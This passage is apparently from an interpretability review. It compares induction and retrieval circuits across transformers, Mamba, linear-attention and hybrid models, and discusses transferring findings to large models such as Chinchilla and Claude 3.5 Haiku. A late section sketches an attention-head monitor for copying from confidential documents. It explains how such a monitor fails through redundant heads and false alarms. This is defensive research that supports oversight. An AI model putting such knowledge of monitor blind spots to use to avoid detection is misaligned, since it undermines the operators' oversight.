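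A direct test would compare models that differ only in their number of layers. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B come close, with 16 and 24 layers, the same residual stream width, and the same training data. But the larger model also has twice as many heads per layer, each half as wide, so a difference in where the heads sit might come from head size rather than depth.

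## Replacing attention: copying in state-space, linear-attention and hybrid models

All the models compared so far read earlier tokens through softmax attention, so they can't show whether induction is only a product of attention. Evidence from other designs mostly suggests that any good sequence model has to learn induction, even if it uses a different mechanism. Models without attention do learn to copy, although less reliably over long texts. In models that combine both designs, the few attention layers do much of the retrieval.

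### A memory of fixed size

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a state of fixed size instead, and updates it at every token. Mamba is the most studied family of such models. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, showed that state-space models are closely related to attention, and they designed Mamba-2 around that connection. With column vectors, one head of Mamba-2 computes

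$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, a matrix, and $y_t$ is the output. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. The vectors $k$, $v$ and $q$ play the same roles as the key, value and query in attention. Mamba computes these vectors and $\alpha_t$ from its input, so it can retain some tokens and let others fade. The original Mamba has a separate decay rate for each entry of the state.

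Starting from an empty state and substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j\le t} \big(\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_t\big)\,(k_j\cdot q_t)\; v_j$$

This is a weighted sum of values, like the output of an attention head. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses such a form to extract attention matrices from Mamba, which lets researchers look for "heads" in a model that has no attention. Unlike attention weights, these weights shrink with distance unless every $\alpha$ in between is close to 1. They also don't have to sum to one, so the usual explanation for first-token heads doesn't apply.

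Linear attention arrives at nearly the same place from the other side. It replaces the softmax with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function:

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,\big(\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)}{\sum_{j\le t} \phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)}$$

*Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) explains that the model can now multiply keys and values first and keep only the running sum of their products, which is a state of fixed size. Apart from the denominator, this is the Mamba-2 recurrence with $\alpha_t$ fixed at 1, a special case that *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) also describes.

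### One example, step by step

Take the text "Harry Potter smiled. Harry", with five tokens, and let $h$, $p$, $s$ and $d$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "Harry", "Potter", "smiled" and the period. Suppose first that every key, value and query is the vector of the current token. The state then contains the terms $hh^{\top}$ and $pp^{\top}$, and the query $h$ returns $h$. The model retrieves the earlier "Harry" but cannot retrieve the "Potter" that follows it. To do that, it needs a key at "Potter" that encodes "Harry". In a transformer, a previous-token head supplies this key.

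Mamba has another part that can do this, a short convolution that each layer applies before the recurrence. It computes a weighted sum of the current token's vector and those of up to three tokens before it. The weights differ between channels (the entries of the vector), so some channels can carry the preceding token while others carry the current one. The key can read from the first group, and the value and query from the second. With $\alpha = 0.9$ throughout, the state develops as follows.

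| After the token | State |
|---|---|
| Harry | Empty, because no token precedes it |
| Potter | $p h^{\top}$ |
| smiled | $0.9\,p h^{\top} + s p^{\top}$ |
| . | $0.81\,p h^{\top} + 0.9\,s p^{\top} + d s^{\top}$ |
| Harry | $0.729\,p h^{\top} + 0.81\,s p^{\top} + 0.9\,d s^{\top} + h d^{\top}$ |

The query at the second "Harry" is $h$, which matches only the first term, so the output is $0.729\,p$ and the model predicts "Potter". If 100 tokens separated the pair from the query, a decay of 0.9 would leave about 0.00003 of the signal, while a decay of 0.999 would leave 0.90. To copy over long distances, Mamba therefore has to keep $\alpha$ close to 1 on tokens that don't matter.

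A single layer does all of this despite the lower bound for one-layer transformers, because the convolution joins neighboring tokens before the lookup, as the "smeared keys" of Olsson and colleagues do.

### What a fixed-size state can't hold

There are $V^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. A model that can copy any of them must end up in a different state after each one, so a state of $b$ bits has to satisfy

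$$b \ge L \log_2 V$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so a state made of 16-bit numbers can hold at most about one token per number. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-size state limits copying in this way, whereas a two-layer transformer can copy exponentially long strings. They also found that pretrained transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

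In practice the recurrence has trouble well before it reaches this limit. Keys with $n$ entries can include at most $n$ that are mutually perpendicular. Suppose a head has stored $m$ pairs with random keys of length 1, without decay. Looking up one pair returns the right value plus a little of every other, and if the values are unrelated, the unwanted part has an expected squared length of

$$\frac{m-1}{n}$$

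When $m = n+1$, the interference is as large as the signal. The right token may still get the highest logit because the interference is spread over many directions, but the margin shrinks with every new pair.

This weakness also appears in ordinary language modeling. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) cites *Zoology* (2023) as showing that associative recall accounts for most of the performance gap between attention models and gated-convolution models. In an associative-recall test, the model reads a list of key-value pairs and must then give the value for one of the keys. This task is the simplest form of induction. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes it as a way to assess new architectures that takes little compute.

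Training should still favor an induction mechanism in these models, because much of the repetition in text occurs over short distances, where a small state is enough. The small state limits how far back and how precisely the mechanism can copy.

### Induction inside Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced the mechanism in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They used path patching on random sequences of the form A B ... A, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart and 128 sequences for each condition. They first replaced the state of one layer, just before the second A, with the state from a run in which B was a different token. In layer 17 this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. Layer 20 had an effect of 0.7 to 2.0, and most other layers had almost none. (Layer 12 is an exception they don't discuss. At the two longest distances,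 its effect of about 2 was larger than that of layer 20.)

Wang and colleagues next looked for where the information enters layer 17. Replacing the input to the recurrence at B changed nothing, but replacing it one token later lowered the logit by 9 to 17. The convolution at that later position covers both A and B, and corrupting either token before the convolution made the prediction fail. Mamba therefore stores the pair one step later than in the worked example, with a key from two tokens back and a value from one token back. They call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it forms.

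They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Both join A to B and later use the second A to look up the pair, but the transformer needs a head in each of two layers, while this Mamba model performs the essential steps in one layer. They acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative, and it covers a single trained model.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared seven architectures under matched conditions in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall, with 32 pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. To find out how the models retrieved the answer, they corrupted the key in the list, then restored the correct internal vector at one position after the first layer. If restoring the vector at the value brings back the correct answer, the first layer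 had stored the key there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring it at the final query brings back the answer, the first layer had already completed the lookup.

The table shows the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models (256 dimensions). Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and linear attention, and DeltaNet is a variant of linear attention.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
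|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based use two layers to solve the task, while Mamba and DeltaNet solve it entirely in the first. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn it.

Arora and colleagues found that the convolution in Mamba's first layer moved the key to the position after the value in nine of the ten Mamba models with non-negligible performance. Wang and colleagues saw the same off-by-one step in a pretrained model. Without the convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, Mamba failed almost completely. A two-token window was enough for most of the gain. That window is too short to reach the key from the position after the value, so a single layer must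 be able to join the key and value without the off-by-one step. Off-by-one storage therefore seems to be a tendency that comes from training rather than a requirement of the architecture.

Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first associates the key with the value and then retrieves that value. Their definition is broad, but it would exclude pointer arithmetic, for example, which never stores the key together with the value.

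Mamba can also build the circuit differently, as shown by a second task called associative "treecall". Related symbols in this task need not be adjacent, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". A convolution with a fixed, short window can't join such pairs reliably. Mamba was nevertheless the best architecture on this task, and with its convolution it still did the lookup in a single layer. Without any convolution it reached 93.4%, and restoring the vector at the value then brought back most of the performance, so this version had learned the two-layer circuit that transformers use. The circuit Mamba learns thus depends on the task and the available parts.

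### The "Mary and John" task in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a harder case in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. In their prompts, three people go somewhere and two of them give something to the third, whose name the model must supply. The model was right about 96% of the time.

Layer 39, at a relative depth of 0.83 (layer number divided by the number of the last layer, counting from zero), was a bottleneck. In one test, the researchers stopped all layers from passing task-specific information between tokens, then reopened layers one at a time, most useful first, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of reopened layers contained layers 39 and 15, and only 18% contained layer 0. Removing layer 0 altogether still ruined performance, so here it seems mainly to process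 each token in place.

Layer 39's convolution also shifts names one position forward. To test whether the state encodes names in a simple way, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the vectors that enter the recurrence for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the answer to the new name more than 95% of the time.

These edits worked across the first three name positions but much less well between a name's first mention and its second. The state therefore distinguishes repeated names from new ones. This model's convolution reaches back only two tokens, too few to find the earlier mention, so some layer before 39 must detect the repetition, as duplicate-token and induction heads do in GPT-2 small. But Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out what the earlier layers do, so there is no evidence yet for counterparts to S-inhibition or copy-suppression heads.

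Wang and colleagues saw the off-by-one shift in their smaller Mamba on a similar task. The shift has now appeared in two released models and in models trained from scratch, across three tasks, so it is one of the better replicated findings about Mamba's internals.

### Gather-and-aggregate heads

Bick and colleagues looked for a retrieval mechanism in models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both identify the correct answer and find the letter that goes with it.

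They describe two steps. First, a gather head collects the words of each option into the option's last token, usually a line break. Then, in a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and gives the most weight to the correct option's summary. Earlier work had found both kinds of head in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. The pair can also explain some of what Wu and colleagues attribute to retrieval heads acting alone.

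To isolate the heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model until MMLU accuracy was about to collapse. In the last two remaining layers, they then kept only the suspected heads. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 25. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model and Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design.

| Model | Gather and aggregate heads kept | Both kinds | Only aggregate | Only gather | Neither |
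|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

They also forced the remaining heads to follow the described pattern, so gather heads could read only within an option and aggregate heads only the summaries. Accuracy did not fall. This is stronger evidence than a similar-looking attention map because it shows the pattern is enough for the task.

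The state-space versions of these heads are less sharply focused. Gather heads read across the boundaries between options, and aggregate heads also weight the tokens near each summary. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the continuous decay of the state, which makes abrupt changes in attention difficult. This decay would also explain why Falcon-Mamba needs more channels yet scores lower.

Llamba is weak evidence of recurrence, however, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer. Its heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as in Llama. Falcon-Mamba is independent of Llama, and its channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64. The relative depths are close, at 0.52 and 0.55 for Llama and 0.56 and 0.57 for Falcon-Mamba, but this compares only two models.

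Bick and colleagues also claim that state-space models spread retrieval over many weak heads. When they disabled 20 retrieval heads, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU, while Llamba-8B fell only from 60.7% to 59.0%. The smaller Llamba-3B fits the claim less well, because it lost ten points when the first ten heads were disabled, more than the comparable Llama model did, and then barely changed as more were disabled. The published ranking of heads for Llama-3.1-8B probably belongs to another model, since it omits both heads in the table above and includes no head numbered above 23, although Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer.

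Swapping layers between models gives better evidence that the weakness is local. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a version of Llamba separately to imitate Llama's. The model scored 64% on knowledge tests, where Llama scored 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Restoring Llama's original attention in a single layer usually had little effect or made the model worse. Restoring it in layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy to 50%, and restoring just one head in that layer raised it to 44%.

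Bick and colleagues say their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in the two architectures. They suggest that small models trained on synthetic tasks may not behave like pretrained ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Arora and colleagues also conclude that Mamba associates first and retrieves afterward, although within one layer. On treecall, their Mamba models switched to using two layers when the convolution was missing or covered only the current token. Arora and colleagues suggest that this ability to use two layers may explain the mechanism Bick and colleagues found.

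### Does retrieval fall to attention in hybrids?

Hybrid models combine many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. They offer a natural experiment, since training can assign retrieval to either kind.

Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues picked out nine of its attention heads and blocked them from reading earlier tokens at the last position. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The Mamba layers were all intact but could not make up for the loss.

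Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found an even sharper division between attention and recurrent layers in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. Removing attention reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, and better prompts did not help the recurrent layers compensate. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval remained nearly perfect and the models retained 84% of their MMLU performance. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

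Their experiment shows that attention is necessary, which is a weaker claim. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) removed the earliest linear-attention layer from several hybrids and left every softmax layer in place. Retrieval accuracy fell to 5% or less. This result alone could mean little, since removing the first layer badly damages ordinary transformers too. But the paper also took the computation that guides retrieval in one hybrid and moved it into another, between models that use Mamba-2 and models that use Gated DeltaNet, and it still worked without any change to the weights. This suggests that the linear layers prepare the query and softmax attention then uses it to find the answer. If so, removing either part would stop retrieval, just as removing either previous-token or induction heads stops induction in a transformer.

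The rest of language modeling depends more on the recurrent components. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested one hybrid that alternates Gated DeltaNet and attention layers and another that runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side. In both models, removing the recurrent components hurt next-word prediction on Wikipedia text more than removing attention did.

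Developers can also impose the division. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by their importance for looking up values in a list. It kept the top 20 as attention heads and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. Only 5 of those 492 mattered as much for retrieval afterward. Because the selection put retrieval in the attention heads, the result shows that the division can work, but not that training would produce it. Zamba2, RecurrentGemma and Jamba are better evidence of what training produces.

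This hybrid design is now common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* names Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H as recent open families with one softmax layer for every few linear ones. It is still unknown whether the largest of these models divide the work between the two kinds of layer in the same way. A larger recurrent state could handle more of the short-range copying, and the ablations above mostly test lookups that favor attention. Running the standard induction test on both kinds of layer, with several distances between the two occurrences of the repeated token, would show at which distances each kind does the copying.

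### Function, algorithm and components

The copying function recurs most widely. Transformers, Mamba, linear-attention models and hybrids all learn to continue a repeated sequence, though their reach is shorter when the state is small. Their development may be similar too. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models with the designs of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent family, using six seeds of each trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer for 4,000 steps of about 0.5 million tokens. As its title states, the models' behavior passes through consistent phases. This is evidence only about outputs, and models can behave alike for different internal reasons. The same 18 training runs could show when induction forms. For this batch size and context length, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts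 that induction starts in a transformer after about 0.4 billion tokens, or step 780, between the saved checkpoints at steps 640 and 1,280.

In all of the few cases researchers have traced, the models use the same basic algorithm. They first join a token to what came before it and later retrieve the pair. The details vary, which matters for editing the circuit. The pair may be stored at the value's position or one position later, and the two steps may take one layer or two.

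The models also seem to represent similar features, though the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M and of their Mamba model, both trained on the Pile. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it, and these correlations averaged 0.74. Matching Pythia to a copy trained from another seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture lowers the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed does. Repeating the comparison with RWKV gave slightly lower values.

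The comparison favors Mamba somewhat, because its 24 layers provide about 590,000 candidate features for each match, twice as many as the second Pythia. This can't be the whole explanation, since searching from Mamba to Pythia instead gave higher correlations with fewer candidates. A bigger limitation is that the closest matches are mostly features for single tokens. Two models with the same vocabulary are bound to share many of those, however they use them.

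*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar figure for activity, 0.78, but a functional similarity of only 0.23 between Mamba and transformer circuits. It also finds that only 5% of features transfer from one to the other. The two studies are compatible if many features respond to the same text but have different effects on what follows.

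The components recur least. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the neurons of Pythia and the corresponding units in Mamba. Mamba's convolution is a counterpart to the previous-token head, but it has a fixed window in every layer, whereas a head has to learn where to attend. The usual test for induction heads, the prefix-matching score, also doesn't carry over directly. With off-by-one storage, a Mamba layer's hidden attention peaks one token after the position the score measures, so a layer that does induction well could score low.

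## Using findings from small models to study large ones

Most evidence about head types comes from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so claims about heads in the most capable models are usually inferences from smaller ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each examined heads in a larger or commercial model of their own. In both cases the methods carried over well, but simple descriptions of individual heads were incomplete.

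### Multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads across 80 layers. A smaller version would have been easier to study, but the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored only 26% when it had to answer with a letter, about the same as guessing, while the large version scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller model did poorly because the training data contained too few multiple-choice questions, not because the task was too hard. Llama-3.1-8B has since scored 68% too, which supports their explanation.

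Lieberum and colleagues first measured each component's direct effect on the logit of the correct letter. The measure resembles Olsson and colleagues' copying score but subtracts the mean over the four letters instead of the whole vocabulary. One run of the model gives this number for every head, so the method stays practical at this size. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a question that had a different answer was enough to make the model mostly give the second question's answer.

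The most useful group, the correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. They rely on earlier heads such as L24H18, which attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the right option. Some other heads attend to all four letters about equally, and some attend mostly to one letter, whichever answer is right.

This pair only loosely resembles the gather and aggregate heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gather head collects an option's words at the option's last token, whereas L24H18 moves them directly to the end of the prompt. Two models can therefore divide the task into similar steps but move information between different token positions.

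Lieberum and colleagues found it harder to establish what the correct-letter heads respond to. Three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough for normal performance, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions encode an option's place in the list. If so, the heads should work with any labels. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did poorly. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to list position and partly to the particular letters.

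### Heads in a production model

Anthropic's researchers have published several studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes it as the company's "lightweight production model", but Anthropic has not published the model's size.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention by splitting the residual stream into features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. If the vector at the current position is $\sum_m a_m u_m$ and the vector at an earlier position is $\sum_n b_n v_n$, then the attention score before the softmax, leaving aside bias and error terms, is

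$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\; u_m W_{QK}\, v_n^{\top}$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms show what the head is matching.

The researchers applied this to a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". As in small models, one set of heads carries "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and later heads use it to find the name. Besides attending to the token after "Aunt", the later heads favor names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because others compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

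*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads throughout Haiku's layers. The early ones often copy literally, while later ones match more loosely, like the translating head in Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. It then copies the token it attends to, as any induction head would. The usual induction score misses such cases because it counts only repeated tokens, so screening a large model with that score could overlook much of its induction.

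A head's role in one task can also be a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues reexamined a head known for measuring line length and found that it also joins the pieces of words and years, such as 1776, that the tokenizer has split. Another head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were of that kind. It appears to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat.

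Even a nearly perfect test result can be misleading about what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, a third head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. This pattern explained only part of the head's behavior on ordinary text.

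Some functions need several heads. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The heads that detect the end of a line usually come in sets of about three. One of them produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, and the others resolve the ambiguity. An April 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method in which each learned feature draws on a weighted combination of heads. If many functions work this way, a search for one head per function will often fail.

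These studies show that induction heads and the two-step circuit behind them exist in Haiku, a commercial model. But they are case studies that don't count the heads of each type, so they can't show whether induction heads are as rare in Haiku as in Pythia or OLMo.

### From a production model back to small ones

The line-breaking result also allowed a test in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted this number with an $R^2$ of 0.985. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) trained similar probes on seven open models.

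| Model | Layer where the probe worked best | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 |

The signal recurs, but its location and strength vary. None of the seven models had its strongest signal in the first two layers. Part of the difference from Haiku may come from the test, because T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters while Gurnee and colleagues used many widths. A probe also can't show which heads compute the count.

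Size doesn't explain which models can predict line breaks. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of them correctly and Pythia 410M predicted 64%, although GPT-2 XL has nearly four times as many parameters. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. Researchers who had started with GPT-2, the field's standard test model, could easily have concluded that language models barely track line length.

### How frontier models differ

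Frontier models also differ from the usual test models in design and training, and the evidence on these differences is uneven. Some models compress the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short vector per token, a design DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes itself as the first interpretability study of this design. Many recent models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) ran standard detectors for induction and retrieval heads on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that imitate DeepSeek-R1, a model trained this way.

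| Difference | Tests so far | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keys and values | Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5; Elhelo and Geva scored heads in Llama-3.1 70B | The model families also differ in data and training |
| Compressed keys and values | *Through the Bottleneck* | One early study can't show which head types recur across such models |
| Sliding-window attention, in which some layers read only recent tokens | Luick found induction in Gemma-2-2B, which has such layers | The test text had 128 tokens and the window has 4,096, so the window made no difference |
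| Mixture-of-experts layers | Xu found induction and previous-token heads in OLMoE; others found retrieval heads in larger models | The largest of these models has about 47 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Longer training | Xu followed OLMoE through 5 trillion tokens | The full set of induction heads was not in place until 1.7 trillion, so still longer training might change it |
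| Reinforcement learning | *From Reasoning to Answer* | The three models learned from another model's answers and did not go through reinforcement learning themselves |

Some new models also replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, which changes where copying happens. A frontier model can combine several of these differences, so testing them one at a time might miss effects that appear only in combination, such as changes to long-distance copying in a model with both sliding windows and compressed keys.

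### What a perfect record can show

Suppose researchers check $n$ models and find a head type in all of them. If a share $q$ of all such models lacked the type, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Models checked, all with the type | Share of models that could still lack it |
|---|---|
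| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A head type found in all seven models examined could therefore still be absent from about a third of all models, although the result doesn't make such a high share likely.

The formula assumes the models are an independent random sample, but released models are not. Many are chat versions of another model or were trained on its outputs, and models from different companies often share training text and published design choices. All 11 models that Wu and colleagues screened had retrieval heads, which gives a limit of 24%. Only about six of them seem to have been trained independently, which raises the limit to 39%. Trott adds that the available models are not representative of possible models, because developers usually build them for particular research or commercial purposes.

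The limit also applies only to models like those in the sample, so even finding a head type in 299 small models would not give a 1% limit for frontier models. A reason to expect the head type in frontier models is better evidence than finding it in more small ones. There is a good reason to expect induction heads, because copying lowers the loss on almost any text that repeats itself. Copy suppression depends on what a model's earlier components predict, so results from GPT-2 are a weaker guide to whether frontier models have it.

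### Moving a monitor to a new model

Suppose a company wants to know when a model copies from a confidential document in its context. In Pythia 1B, the induction head L4H4 attends to the next word of the document while the model copies, so the company builds a monitor that raises an alarm when this head gives the document more than 0.3 of its attention. If the company then wants to use the monitor on a much larger model, the safest approach is to treat the Pythia 1B result as a hypothesis and test it on the larger model.

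When studying the large model, the company can reuse the hypothesis that some head attends to the next word in the source whenever the model copies. It can also reuse the test on repeated random tokens after adapting it to the new tokenizer. The label L4H4 won't identify the matching head in the large model, because head numbers are arbitrary.

The company then has to find the head again. It should screen every layer, since the relative depth of induction heads varies widely and middle-layer heads are hard to match even between retrained copies of one model. In a model with as many heads as Chinchilla, about 13 heads would exceed the 95th percentile on two unrelated scores by chance, so the screen should also require a minimum level of attention. Haiku's looser induction heads are a reason to include documents that the model has to translate or reword, since a test on random tokens doesn't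 cover those tasks.

The company also needs new data to set the alarm threshold. It should run the new head on ordinary text, with and without copying, and measure the false alarm rate. Even if the head exceeds the threshold on only one ordinary token in 1,000, 63% of 1,000-token replies will trigger a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A head with several functions will raise more false alarms. For example, a monitor that read Haiku's line-length head would also react to years and split words.

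Finally, the company should remove the head and check whether the model can still copy, removing random heads as a control. If the model still copies, other heads can do the same work, and a monitor that reads only this head may miss the copying. This is the main danger for a monitor, and Haiku's compensation makes it likely. In a model with 5,120 heads, 3% to 10% would be roughly 150 to 500, so the monitor would probably have to read a group of heads.

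Venkatesh expects monitors to be more consistent in models with shared keys and values, because in Qwen2.5 the same heads dominated factual recall on easier and harder sets of facts. But that result could be due to the model's training rather than its design. The company should repeat the tests after further training whatever the design, since heads can lose their roles.

### Would automation make generalization unnecessary?

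Trott considers the objection that if software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers could measure each model directly and would not need to generalize from others.

He replies that a theory of generalization describes what makes two models alike or different, so having one would itself be a sign of progress in the field. He adds that automated analysis would produce a huge number of results about individual models, and researchers would need shared terms to describe where the models agree and differ.

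These replies defend the theory's scientific value, but they largely concede that a company has little reason to rely on results from Pythia if it can easily test its own model for induction heads. The stronger reply is that automated tools also depend on generalization. Researchers develop them on some models and assume that they will work on others, so whatever a tool misses in the first models, it will miss in the others too. Kamath and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier automated circuit diagrams treated attention patterns as fixed and left out why heads attended where they did, which made the diagrams useless for many prompts. T-Tech found that automatically generated labels for features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position.

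Automation also does little for outside researchers, who can't run such tools on closed models and still have to draw inferences from open ones.
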